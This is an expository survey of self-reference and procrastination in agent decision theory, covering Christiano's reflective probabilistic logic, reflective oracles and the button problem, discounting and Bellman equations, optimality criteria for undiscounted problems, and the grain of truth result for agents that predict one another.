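Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. A language that could do so would contain a version of the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not true. Christiano proposed replacing truth with probability. With Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, he proved that a language can contain a function P that gives its own "subjective probability" for every sentence, including sentences about P. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result.

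The probabilities have to be coherent. Every theorem has probability 1, every contradiction has probability 0, and the probability of A is the sum of the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B". They also have to satisfy a reflection principle, which Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, states for every sentence φ and all numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

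For example, if P(φ) is 0.42, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) lies between 0.41 and 0.43, and also to the statement that it lies between 0.4199 and 0.4201. A slightly modified converse also holds. If the system assigns positive probability to "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b", then P(φ) is in that range.

The system can know its own probabilities to within any margin, but it cannot always know them exactly. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the system gives the sentence a probability of 20%, the reflection principle makes it certain that this probability is below 30%. It is then certain that the sentence is true, so it should have given it 100%. If the system instead gives the sentence 40%, it is certain that the probability is above 30%, so it should have given the sentence 0%.

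That leaves only 30%. The system is then certain that the probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but it doesn't know whether it is below 30%. It gives a 30% chance to "below 30%", which is the sentence itself, and a 70% chance to "30% or more". In the discussion of the post, one of the result's authors was happy to accept this limit, because programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers either.

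A graph shows why a consistent answer exists. Its horizontal axis is x, the probability the system assigns to the sentence, and its vertical axis is the probability the reflection principle then requires. The required value is 1 when x is below 0.3 and 0 when x is above it. At 0.3 the principle allows any value from 0 to 1, so a vertical line joins the two levels. An assignment is consistent when the required value equals x, which happens where the vertical line crosses the diagonal at 0.3. If the system's beliefs about its own probabilities had to be exact, the required value at 0.3 would be 0, so there would be no vertical line and the graph would not meet the diagonal.

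Christiano et al. use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to do this for all sentences at once. The theorem shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to compute it.

The system satisfies the reflection principle but cannot believe that it does. Let R be the claim that P is coherent and satisfies the principle. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "the probability of 'R implies G' is below 1".

1. Suppose R is true and the probability of "R implies G" is below 1. By the principle, P gives probability 1 to that fact, so it also gives probability 1 to G and to "R implies G". This is a contradiction, so if R is true, G is false.
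2. The system can prove this, so it is certain that R implies "not G".
3. Suppose the system gave R a positive probability. It would give "R and not G" the same probability, so the probability of "R implies G" would be below 1. Since the system does satisfy the principle, it would be certain of that fact, and so of G. But it can't be certain of G while "R and not G" has a positive probability.

The system therefore gives R probability 0, although R is true. Like a consistent theory, it cannot fully endorse its own reasoning. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, it was not known whether an agent with this logic could get past the Löbian obstacle.

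### The button with probabilities

Fallenstein proved in 2014 that the procrastination paradox affects probabilistic logic, in a brief technical report titled *Procrastination in probabilistic logic* (MIRI, *New paper*, 2014). Jessica Taylor, another MIRI researcher, noted that the proof does not use recursion to define the claim that someone presses the button in the future. A short argument without that recursion needs little more than the reflection principle.

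Imagine an endless line of agents that all use the same P. Let E(n) be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button". Each agent follows this rule:

Agent n waits if P gives E(n) a probability of at least 99%. Otherwise it presses.

We can now show that every agent waits:

1. Suppose that for some n, the probability of E(n) is below 99%.
2. If some agent after n+1 presses, then some agent after n presses. So the probability of E(n+1) is also below 99%.
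3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that the probability of E(n+1) is below 99%.
4. By the rule, the system is then certain that agent n+1 presses. That makes it certain of E(n), which contradicts step 1.

So every E(n) has a probability of at least 99%, and nobody presses. Requiring the agents to be completely certain of a later press before they wait does not help, because the same four steps show that they are always certain.

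The system's beliefs are coherent but badly wrong. Suppose it gives every E(n) probability 1. Then for each particular agent, the reflection principle and the rule make the system certain that the agent waits, yet it is also certain that some agent presses. A consistent but ω-inconsistent theory has the same defect, and in both cases the expected press comes only at a nonstandard step.

Researchers looked for a weaker reflection principle that would block the proof by stopping the system from concluding that a later press is almost certain. At the workshop, two participants were also trying to combine Christiano's logic with parametric polymorphism or with a chain of theories that trust only one another's consistency. Neither effort seems to have produced a finished system.

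### An oracle that answers some questions at random

Programs that try to predict each other have a similar difficulty with self-reference. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are ordinary programs and each simulates the other to predict its choice, neither simulation ever ends. No fixed prediction would work either, because the player predicted to lose would switch.

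Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve this by letting the predictions be random. Their programs can toss biased coins and can consult an oracle O, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program M, which must return 0 or 1 and must halt with probability 1, and a rational number p between 0 and 1. The oracle is reflective if its answers follow these rules:

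- If M returns 1 with a probability above p, then O(M, p) is 1.
- If M returns 1 with a probability below p, then O(M, p) is 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random.

Consider a program that asks the oracle about itself with p = 0.3 and returns the opposite of the answer. If the program returned 1 with probability above 0.3, the oracle would always answer 1, so the program would always return 0. If the probability were below 0.3, the oracle would always answer 0, so the program would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly 0.3, and the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. These probabilities match the system's beliefs about Yudkowsky's sentence.

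Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists for all such questions at once. For suitable finite sets of questions, they give a more elementary proof based on game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly random ones, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Every game with finitely many players and choices has one. The proof turns each question into a player who can choose 1 or 0. The payoff for choosing 1 is the probability that M returns 1, and the payoff for choosing 0 is p. In equilibrium, the player chooses 1 when the probability is higher than p and 0 when it is lower, and these are the answers the oracle must give. Additional players copy these choices, because a program may query the oracle several times with the same question and needs independent answers.

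Reflective oracles can disagree with one another. Suppose a program asks the oracle about its own output with p = 0.5 and returns the answer unchanged. The oracle may always answer 1, always answer 0, or give each answer half the time. All three satisfy the rules, because whatever the oracle answers becomes true.

An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose that action 0 wins $20, with a utility of 1, and action 1 wins $15, with a utility of 0.75. The agent describes a coin that lands heads with this probability:

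(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2

Here the probability of heads is 0.375. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above or below one half, and takes the action with the number the oracle returns. Since 0.375 is below one half, the oracle returns 0, so the agent takes action 0 and wins $20. If the actions were equally good, the probability would be exactly one half, and the agent might take either.

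### A press that everyone expects

Taylor used these oracles to restate the button problem. There is an agent for each number i. The program A(i) returns 1 if agent i presses, and B(i) returns 1 if agent i or a later agent presses:

A(i) = 1 − O(B(i+1), 1)

B(i) = A(i) or B(i+1)

Pressing is worth 1, and waiting is worth the probability that a later agent presses. If that probability is below 1, the oracle returns 0 and agent i presses. If it is 1, pressing and waiting are equally good, and the oracle may return either 0 or 1.

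If the second line simply ran B(i+1), which ran B(i+2), and so on, the program might never halt. Taylor's version instead uses the oracle to draw a random bit with the right probability. B(i) therefore depends only on agent i and on the oracle's answers about what comes next, and never checks the whole line of agents for a press.

The rules force every B(i) to return 1 with certainty. Suppose the probability for some B(i) were below 1. B(i) returns 1 whenever B(i+1) does, so the probability for B(i+1) would also be below 1. Agent i would then be certain to press, which would make the probability for B(i) equal to 1, contradicting the assumption.

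But once B(i+1) is certain to return 1, B(i) is too, whatever agent i does. The oracle's rules therefore do not restrict the agents. The table shows four patterns of behaviour that are consistent with those rules if each agent decides independently.

| Chances that agents 0, 1, 2, ... press | Real chance that anyone presses | Probability that B(0) returns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, ... | 1 | 1 |
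| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ... | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, ... | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the oracle's answers imply that the button will certainly be pressed, though nobody presses it. Each agent waits because the next B is certain to return 1, and that B returns 1 because the one after it does. With probabilistic logic, the agents all had to wait because their rule was to wait when they were sure enough of a later press. Here, the oracle's answers could also lead them all to press, but they don't have to.

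A designer can't fix this by telling the agents to press whenever the two options are equally good. An agent following that instruction would have to find out whether the probability was exactly 1, but the oracle's answer is unconstrained in that case.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who decide with a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, provided there are finitely many players and the program describing their world halts. The theorem doesn't cover the button game, which has an endless line of agents. A program that searched the line for a press would never halt if they all waited. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out waiting forever, even though that is not an equilibrium, since any one agent could raise everyone's utility from 0 to 1 by pressing.

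### A small chance that the process stops

The result changes if waiting carries a risk. Suppose that after each wait the process continues only with probability γ, and otherwise ends with the button unpressed. For expected utility, this is the same as discounting by a factor of γ per step.

Waiting now leads to a press with probability γ times the probability that B(i+1) returns 1. That is at most γ, whatever the oracle answers about later agents. With γ = 0.99, waiting is worth at most 0.99 and pressing is worth 1. Because the two are never equal, the oracle's answer is fully determined, and agent i presses, as does every other agent. The only consistent assignment of probabilities makes every A(i) and B(i) certain to return 1, and this time the expectation is correct.

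The risk also rules out false expectations about agents that cannot press the button. Suppose the button is broken and γ is 0.9. The probability for B(i) is then 0.9 times the probability for B(i+1). If B(0) had a probability of 0.5, B(1) would need about 0.56, B(6) about 0.94 and B(7) about 1.05, which is impossible. Any positive starting value eventually leads to a probability above 1, so the only consistent value is 0. Without the risk, the probabilities for B(i) and B(i+1) only have to be equal, so any constant from 0 to 1 would be consistent.

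A risk of stopping at every step does not rule out consistent but false beliefs if the risks shrink too quickly. If the chances of continuing are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, the process has a 1/2 chance of going on forever. With the broken button, the true probability of a press is 0, but the probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on also satisfy all the equations, because 1/2 is 3/4 of 2/3, 2/3 is 8/9 of 3/4, and so on.

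These false expectations could also mislead agents whose button works. Suppose that pressing at each step is worth 10% less than the corresponding number in that series: 0.45 at step 0, 0.6 at step 1, 0.675 at step 2 and so on. An oracle could lead the first agent to value waiting at 0.5, the second at 2/3 and the third at 3/4. Every agent would strictly prefer to wait, so none would ever get anything.

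### Continuity and the missing theorem

Along with the button construction, Taylor reported a condition suggested by Fallenstein that would exclude such cases. The condition is that utility depends continuously on the agents' actions, meaning that sufficiently late actions can have only a small effect on it. Boker and colleagues' definition of a discounting rule, described earlier, has the same requirement.

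The original button goal violates this condition because what the agents do after any step, however late, can determine whether the goal is met. The example with shrinking risks also violates it because, seen from the start, the plan to press at step 1,000,000 is worth 0.45, the same as pressing at once. A fixed γ below 1 and a finite horizon each satisfy the condition.

Continuity helps rule out false expectations. Suppose we trace an agent's expectation through the next N steps. The equations tie the expectation to what the agents do during those steps, so any error has to come from beliefs about what happens after step N. If utility is continuous, the effect of those beliefs on the expectation shrinks toward zero as N grows. We can make N as large as we like, so the initial expectation has to be correct. A full theorem would also have to show that agents with correct expectations about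 one another choose the best overall plan.

Taylor hoped that someone could prove such an optimality theorem for reflective oracles and perhaps adapt the solution to Christiano's logic. Commenters on her post disputed whether an agent should have a continuous utility function.

The theorem appears never to have been published in this general form. The closest results assume discounting. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), which Taylor and Fallenstein wrote with Jan Leike, concerns agents that learn about an environment that may contain other agents. It proves that for every environment in a large class defined with a reflective oracle, a program with access to that oracle can follow an optimal policy. When there are two actions, the program asks the oracle which has the higher value and takes the one the oracle indicates. If they are equally good, the oracle may answer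 at random, and either action is optimal. Deterministic optimal policies also exist, but programs with the oracle typically cannot compute them.

The 2016 theorem doesn't fully answer Taylor's question. Its program uses the value of the best possible future, which the proof builds up from finite calculations. Taylor's agents instead take their successors' behaviour as given and have to form a correct expectation of it. The theorem shows that a program with the oracle can follow an optimal policy, but not that every consistent set of expectations would lead a chain of separate agents to follow it.

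*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves a similar theorem for players in games that unfold over time. The theorem covers any discount weights, provided a program can estimate their total from a given time onwards. Fallenstein and Soares needed almost the same condition for their discounted sums.

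## What horizons and discounting do to the equations of sequential choice

The procrastination paradox also appears in ordinary dynamic programming, where nobody has to prove anything about a successor. Richard Bellman built this standard mathematical method for choosing a sequence of actions on what he named the principle of optimality. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the principle is that whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the resulting situation. An agent can therefore choose one action at a time, as long as it knows how much each resulting situation is worth.

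### The button as an equation

Let V be the value of facing the unpressed button, assuming the best possible choices from then on. Pressing pays 1 and ends the task. Waiting pays nothing and leads back to the same situation, which is again worth V. Bellman's equation sets the value of a situation equal to the value of the best available action:

V = max(1, V)

The correct value is 1, since the agent can get 1 by pressing and can never get more. But every number above 1 also satisfies the equation. Reflective oracles allowed false expectations for much the same reason. An agent that believes V = 2 compares 1 for pressing with 2 for waiting, so it waits. It then faces the same choice again, so it keeps waiting and never earns anything, although nothing it experiences at any step contradicts its belief.

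Even an agent that knows the correct value can wait forever. If V = 1, pressing and waiting are both worth 1, so waiting is one of the best actions at every step, but an agent that always waits earns 0.

Bertsekas (2016), in *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming*, analyses the same problem in terms of costs and shows how two standard algorithms behave on it. Value iteration starts with a guess for V and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the equation. If it starts at 0, it moves to 1 and stays there, but if it starts at 5, it stays at 5. Policy iteration calculates what the current plan earns, then switches to whatever looks best given those earnings. If it starts with a plan that never presses, which earns 0, it switches to pressing. Pressing earns 1, so waiting one step now looks just as good, and the algorithm may switch back to always waiting. It can alternate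 between the two plans forever.

A rule that favours pressing in a tie would fix this, but it would be wrong for other problems of the same form. Suppose an agent owes a debt of 1 that bears no interest and never falls due. If its current plan is to pay, paying now and paying one step later cost the same, but the best plan is to put off the payment forever, which costs nothing. Bertsekas notes that the right way to break such ties may not be obvious in general.

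David Blackwell studied undiscounted problems whose rewards are never negative, such as the button problem, and called this study positive dynamic programming. His earlier results for discounted problems do not generally extend to them (Peerzada, 2024, *Positive Dynamic Programming*).

### Why discounting leaves one solution

If the agent discounts by a factor γ per step, the equation becomes:

V = max(1, γV)

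With γ = 0.9, V = 2 no longer solves the equation, because the right-hand side is 1.8. Any solution above 1 would have to equal 0.9 times itself, which is impossible, so the only solution is V = 1. Pressing is then worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.9, so the agent presses.

A more general argument covers problems with many situations. If two guesses at the values differ by at most d in any situation, applying the right-hand side of Bellman's equation to both gives results that differ by at most γd. The immediate rewards are the same for both guesses. The values of the next situations differ by at most d, and discounting reduces this to γd. Choosing the best action can't make the difference larger, because if each action's value differs by at most γd between the guesses, so does the highest value.

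A contraction is a rule that always shrinks the distance between two inputs to at most γ times what it was, for some fixed γ below 1. It can have at most one solution, meaning an input that the rule leaves unchanged. If there were two solutions a distance d apart, applying the rule would leave them d apart, but it would also have to bring them within γd of each other, which is impossible because γd is less than d.

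The same argument shows that, with discounting, value iteration corrects any bad guess. With γ = 0.9, a guess of 5 becomes 4.5, then 4.05, and reaches 1 after 16 rounds. With γ = 0.99 this takes 161 rounds, and without discounting the guess stays at 5.

The argument needs d to be finite, so it applies only to bounded guesses. If the agent's estimate of V can depend on the date, the values 2, 2.22, 2.47 and so on, each 0.9 times the next, also satisfy the equation with γ = 0.9. The agent can rule them out because they grow without limit, like the false expectations about the broken button. Bertsekas states the general result that, with discounting and bounded costs, the correct values are the only bounded solution and value iteration finds them from any bounded starting point.

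### Keeping value and collecting it

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage's 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must* gave a test for optimal plans that works with or without discounting. Sudderth's *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (1972) extended the test to a larger class of payoffs.

To apply the test, add the rewards that the agent has collected so far to the most it could still expect to earn from its present situation. With discounting, count both amounts at their value at the start. The plan must meet two conditions:

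- It is thrifty, meaning that this sum never falls on average. Groenewegen (1981), in *Characterization of Optimal Strategies in Dynamic Games*, uses the name "conserving" and describes the condition as the absence of any irrecoverable loss.
- It is equalizing, meaning that the part of the sum still to be earned shrinks to zero in the long run.

The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) give a short proof for rewards that are never negative. The proof tracks the sum of the rewards collected so far and the most the agent can still expect to earn. At the start, the agent has collected nothing, so this sum equals the value of the best possible plan. No action can raise it on average. In the long run, it approaches what the plan earns plus whatever the agent leaves uncollected. The plan therefore earns the best possible value exactly when its actions never lower the sum on average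 and the agent leaves nothing uncollected. Karatzas and Sudderth (2010) write in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* that this result holds "in great generality".

In the undiscounted problem, an agent that always waits has collected 0 after any number of steps and could still earn 1. The plan is thrifty because the sum of these amounts stays at 1, but it is not equalizing because the amount still to be earned also stays at 1. The argument for procrastination relies only on thriftiness. Each wait does lose nothing, but an agent that always waits never collects the reward.

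Discounting changes the result for both conditions. With γ = 0.9, one wait reduces the sum from 1 to 0.9, so waiting is no longer thrifty. The second condition now holds whatever the agent does, because anything it could earn after step t is worth at most 0.9^t at the start, which shrinks to zero as t grows. An agent with bounded, discounted rewards therefore only has to check that no single action gives up value.

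*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a similar assumption in a proof meant to show that if there is an optimal plan, there is also a stationary one, whose actions depend only on the current situation. (Blackwell proved a result of this kind in 1970, according to Celebratio Mathematica.) The proof delays an optimal plan by one step and fills the gap with the plan's first action. The new plan is also optimal, and repeating the delay many times suggests that the agent could use the first action forever.

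With the undiscounted button, "wait once, then press" is an optimal plan, so this reasoning would lead to waiting forever. The proof avoids this mistake by assuming horizon continuity, which requires the utility of following a plan for n steps and then doing something else to approach the utility of the original plan as n grows. The undiscounted button violates this assumption for the same reason it violates Fallenstein's continuity condition. Pressing at once is still an optimal stationary plan, but this proof's method can't produce it from a plan that waits.

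### Deadlines that recede

Suppose that only presses at steps 1 to N count. Backward induction starts at step N, where an agent that has not yet pressed must press because no later press counts. Pressing and waiting therefore tie at every earlier step, so waiting until step N is optimal, as is pressing earlier.

If the deadline is step N, the agent that waits as long as possible waits N − 1 times and then presses. At step 50, for example, it waits whenever the deadline is later than step 50. As N grows, its plan therefore approaches one that never presses, which earns 0 even though every plan in the series earns 1. So an agent can't safely plan for an endless future by solving longer and longer finite problems and doing whatever the solutions agree on.

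With this button, the agent could avoid the trouble by pressing early whenever there was a tie. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes a problem without ties. In a slightly renumbered version, pressing at step n gives a reward of n/(n+1), which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and so on. If there is a deadline, the only best time to press is the deadline itself. As the deadline recedes, the best plan again turns into never pressing, which Hutter summarizes as "Immortal agents are lazy", although the agent could have received almost 1.

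### The best date for an improving button

Without discounting or a deadline, there is no best time to press this improving button, because pressing one step later always yields more. An agent that has not yet pressed can still earn a reward as close to 1 as it likes, so the value of its situation is 1. Pressing at step n yields only n/(n+1) and loses the rest of that value, so it is not thrifty. Never pressing is thrifty but not equalizing, so no plan meets both of Dubins and Savage's conditions. An agent that knows the correct value and always takes the better action will wait forever, and no tie-breaking rule can prevent this.

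With discounting, pressing at step n is worth γ^n × n/(n+1). To find the best date, compare each step with the next. Moving the press from step n to step n + 1 multiplies its worth by

γ × (n+1)² / ((n+1)² − 1)

This is at least 1 exactly when n + 1 is no greater than 1/√(1−γ), so the best step is 1/√(1−γ) rounded down. If γ is 0.99, the best step is 10, which ties with step 9 and gives a reward of 10/11, or about 0.91. If γ is 0.9999, it is step 100, which ties with step 99 and gives a reward of about 0.99.

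*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that an optimal plan always exists if the discount weights have a finite sum, assuming bounded rewards and finitely many possible actions and observations. But for the improving button, the best date to press depends on γ, which the designer has to choose, and no value of γ below 1 gives the best undiscounted result. As γ approaches 1, the best date gets later without bound, and the plan again becomes never to press. Hutter warns that, in general, the limit of discounted plans can perform very poorly.

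The weights can also shrink by a factor that changes from step to step. Hutter considers weights of 1/(k(k+1)) at step k of the agent's life, which make an agent more patient as it gets older. With these weights, a new agent would press the improving button at its first opportunity, an agent that had lived through 100 steps would press at the seventh opportunity, and one that had lived through 1,000 steps at the 22nd.

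A finite horizon also has to end on a fixed date to prevent endless delay. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the present step and the next one. Faced with the improving button, it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and plans to press then. When that step comes, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and puts off the press again, so it never presses. Discount weights that depend on the distance from the present can cause a similar change of plan, unless each is a constant multiple of the one before. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) found in simulations that hyperbolic discounting, which falls steeply at first and then more slowly, can make an agent procrastinate.

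### Rewards that outgrow the discount

Discounting solves the original button problem only because the reward doesn't grow too fast. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that pressing pays 1 at step 0 and one ninth more with every step of delay. This growth exactly cancels the discount, as it did with the discounted sums that Fallenstein and Soares compare. If V_n is the value of facing the button at step n, the equation is:

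V_n = max((1/0.9)^n, 0.9 × V_(n+1))

Measured from step 0, the value at step n is W_n = 0.9^n × V_n, and the equation becomes W_n = max(1, W_(n+1)). This is the undiscounted equation again, and every constant from 1 upwards solves it. The contraction argument doesn't exclude these solutions, because it applies only to bounded values and even the correct values V_n are unbounded.

If the reward grows faster than this, waiting becomes strictly better at every step.

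Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes an agent with a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step but takes a fixed amount of utility to maintain. With γ = 0.9, a reservoir of 100 is worth 100 if the agent taps it now and 180, minus maintenance, if it waits one step. Waiting also has the higher value at every later step, so the agent never taps the reservoir. It loses utility to maintenance forever and does worse than an agent that never had a reservoir.

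Casper also describes a gamble in which the agent starts with $2 and can quit or flip a coin. Heads multiplies the winnings by some factor above 2. Tails ends the game, wipes out the winnings and costs the agent $1 on the first flip, $2 on the second and so on. If heads triples the winnings, the first flip replaces a certain $2 with an average of $2.50, and every later flip looks favourable too. But an agent that always flips is certain to lose eventually. Even a small risk of stopping made the agents in the previous section press the button, whereas here the winnings grow fast enough to outweigh a risk of one half at every step.

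Unbounded rewards don't always cause this trouble. If pressing at step n pays n, an agent with γ = 0.9 does equally well to press at step 9 or step 10, and worse at any other step. The reward has no upper limit, but its proportional growth per step eventually falls below one ninth, the rate needed to offset the discount. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* allows discount factors above 1 in some situations, as long as there is enough discounting in the long run.

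### Small errors at every step

An agent that estimates values can't always tell two close ones apart. Suppose it accepts any action whose value is within 0.001 of the best, where each value assumes the best possible choices afterwards. With the original button and γ = 0.999, pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.999, so the agent may wait. It faces the same comparison at the next step and may wait again. If it always waits, it loses the entire reward, even though each wait seemed to lose only 0.001.

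To see how bad this can get in general, let ε be the loss that an agent accepts at each step, and let L be the largest total loss that it can suffer from any situation. Bounded rewards and discounting make L finite. The present action costs the agent at most ε. From the next step onwards it can lose at most L, which counts for γL now. So L is at most ε + γL, which means:

L ≤ ε/(1−γ)

For the agent with the button, ε and 1 − γ are both 0.001, so the bound is 1. The agent that always waits loses exactly this much, so no smaller bound holds without further assumptions. Bertsekas derives a bound with the same factor, 1/(1−γ), for the error in certain estimates of a problem's costs.

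The agent rejects waiting only if its tolerance is smaller than 1 − γ. A designer who moves γ closer to 1 to make the agent more patient must therefore make its estimates more accurate. At γ = 0.9999, a tolerance of 0.0001 is too large. At γ = 0.999, rounding values to two decimal places makes waiting look as good as pressing.

A limit on the total loss works better than a limit on each step's loss. An agent that tracks its losses and allows itself to lose at most 0.01 in total can wait at most ten steps at γ = 0.999. Such a limit also gives acceptable times to press the undiscounted improving button, since pressing at step 99 yields 0.99 and no plan can yield more than 1. Sudderth gives exact conditions for a plan to come within a given amount of the best value, a problem that Dubins and Savage had not considered.

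### Criteria for undiscounted problems

Researchers have proposed several ways to compare plans over an endless future without choosing a discount factor. The simplest is the average reward per step. Pressing either button earns a reward only once, so its average over 1,000 steps is at most 0.001, and over an endless future it is 0. Never pressing also averages 0, so this criterion gives the agent no reason to press. A single press is a transient, meaning something that happens before a system settles down, and *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC* (2021) notes that average reward disregards transients.

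If pressing the original button started a reward of 1 at every later step, the average reward would be 1 if the agent ever pressed it and 0 if it never did. When the agent pressed would make no difference, because, as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out, changing finitely many terms does not affect an infinite average. The agent could again justify each delay.

Overtaking counts one plan as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its running total is never lower. With the original button, pressing at step 0 and pressing at step 5 tie because their totals are the same from step 5 onwards. Both are better than never pressing. With the improving button, pressing at any step is worse than pressing at the next one, and never pressing is worse than pressing at any step.

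Two related criteria are average overtaking, which averages the difference between the plans' running totals, and 1-optimality, which uses the difference between their discounted totals as γ approaches 1. *Criterion Equivalence in Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Lippman, 1969) shows that they select the same plans when there are finitely many situations and actions. According to *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (2017), both can distinguish between plans with the same average reward. For the original button, both criteria reject never pressing but rank all pressing dates equally. For example, the discounted total from pressing at once exceeds the total from pressing at step 5 by 1 − γ^5, which shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

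*Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) also treats the undiscounted problem as a limit of discounted ones, and it led to a stricter criterion. A plan is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ sufficiently close to 1. Pressing the original button at once is optimal for every γ below 1, so it is Blackwell optimal, and no plan that delays is.

| Criterion | Original button | Improving button |
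|---|---|---|
| Average reward | All plans tie, including never pressing | All plans tie, including never pressing |
| Overtaking, average overtaking and 1-optimality | All dates tie, and never pressing is worse | Each date is worse than the next, and never pressing is worst |
| Blackwell optimality | Press at once | No optimal plan |

A Blackwell-optimal agent still waits when waiting brings a larger reward. If pressing now gave a reward of 0.9 and pressing at any later step gave 1, waiting one step would be better for every γ above 0.9, so the agent would wait once and then press. Under Blackwell optimality, timing matters only in choosing between plans that are otherwise equally good. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the criterion in this way to look for language models that give the shortest responses without becoming less accurate.

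No date for pressing the improving button is optimal under the criterion, because the best date keeps getting later as γ approaches 1. Step 10, for instance, is optimal only for values of γ from 0.99 to about 0.9917. This is consistent with the classical theorem, restated in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026), that every finite problem has a Blackwell-optimal plan. The improving button isn't a finite problem, because it needs a different situation for every date, while the original button has only two, pressed and unpressed. *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming* (Flynn, 1974) shows that with infinitely many situations, a Blackwell-optimal plan can also fail to have the best average reward, even when rewards are bounded.

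## Discounted agents that predict themselves and other agents

Dynamic programming usually assumes that the agent knows how its environment works. An agent that has to learn this may share its environment with other agents that are also learning, or may have to learn what it will do itself. The most developed positive results on self-reference concern such agents, and nearly all of these results rely on discounting.

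### The grain of truth

Suppose two players repeat a game forever, and each tries to predict the other. The first player's best choice depends on the second player's strategy, which depends on what the second player expects of the first, and so on. Game theorists traditionally end this regress by assuming that the players are in a Nash equilibrium. That assumption doesn't explain why players who don't know each other's strategies would reach one.

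In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied repeated games in which each player starts with probabilities for the other's possible strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule after every round, and plays the best response to its current beliefs. They showed that if each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability, however small, on the other's actual strategy, their play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than ε by switching strategy.

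The condition is hard to meet because the players' strategies depend on their beliefs. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives an example in which it holds. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until somebody defects, and will defect from then on. The best response to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so both players' beliefs can be correct. If the possible strategies also include copying the other player's last move, the best response may not be among them.

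Adding the missing strategy to the list doesn't solve the problem, because a player who takes the new strategy into account has different beliefs and therefore a different best response, which may also be missing (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*). A solution needs a fixed point, meaning a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

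### A set of strategies that contains its own best responses

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein use the set of all strategies that a program can compute with the help of a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Ordinary programs would not be enough, because a player cannot tell in general which of them halt, and so cannot list exactly those that give usable predictions. When a program might not halt, the oracle fills in the missing probability. Every program then gives a prediction, and a player can average the predictions using its own weights.

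The proof needs discounting to show that the best response is also in the set. A program estimates the value of an action by considering all possible futures up to some step T and ignoring everything after that. If the discount weights have a finite sum that the program can compute, it can make the resulting error arbitrarily small by increasing T, as with Fallenstein and Soares's discounted sums. The oracle can then compare the actions.

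With the undiscounted button, the program could only search for a press. Finding one would establish that the value was 1. If no press ever came, the search would run forever without establishing that the value was 0, and the oracle could fill in the missing probability as if somebody had pressed the button. The agent could then expect a press that never comes, as in Taylor's endless line of agents.

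No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable: a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answers, although there may be no way to tell how close each guess is. The program fixes rough answers to the first few questions, runs the programs in those questions for a few steps to look for contradictions, and then adds more questions, precision and running time. If it finds no consistent way to continue, it goes back and changes earlier answers, but it changes each answer only finitely many times.

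### Learning to play an equilibrium

A grain of truth is not always enough for players to approach an equilibrium if they don't know which game they are playing. Suppose a player believes that departing from a certain plan will very probably end all its future reward. It may then follow the plan forever and never find out that it was wrong. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show that this can happen in Matching Pennies. With suitable initial beliefs, one player always shows the same side, and the other follows a fixed sequence that doesn't fully exploit this. Both players update correctly, but they never approach an equilibrium.

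Their remedy is Thompson sampling, which makes the agents explore. Each agent picks one possible environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and follows the best plan for that environment for a while. It then updates its beliefs and picks again. If all the agents do this, then for any ε > 0, the probability that an agent's strategy is within ε of the best response to the others approaches 1. The agents may still have false beliefs about situations that never arise, so their strategies need not be good responses in those situations.

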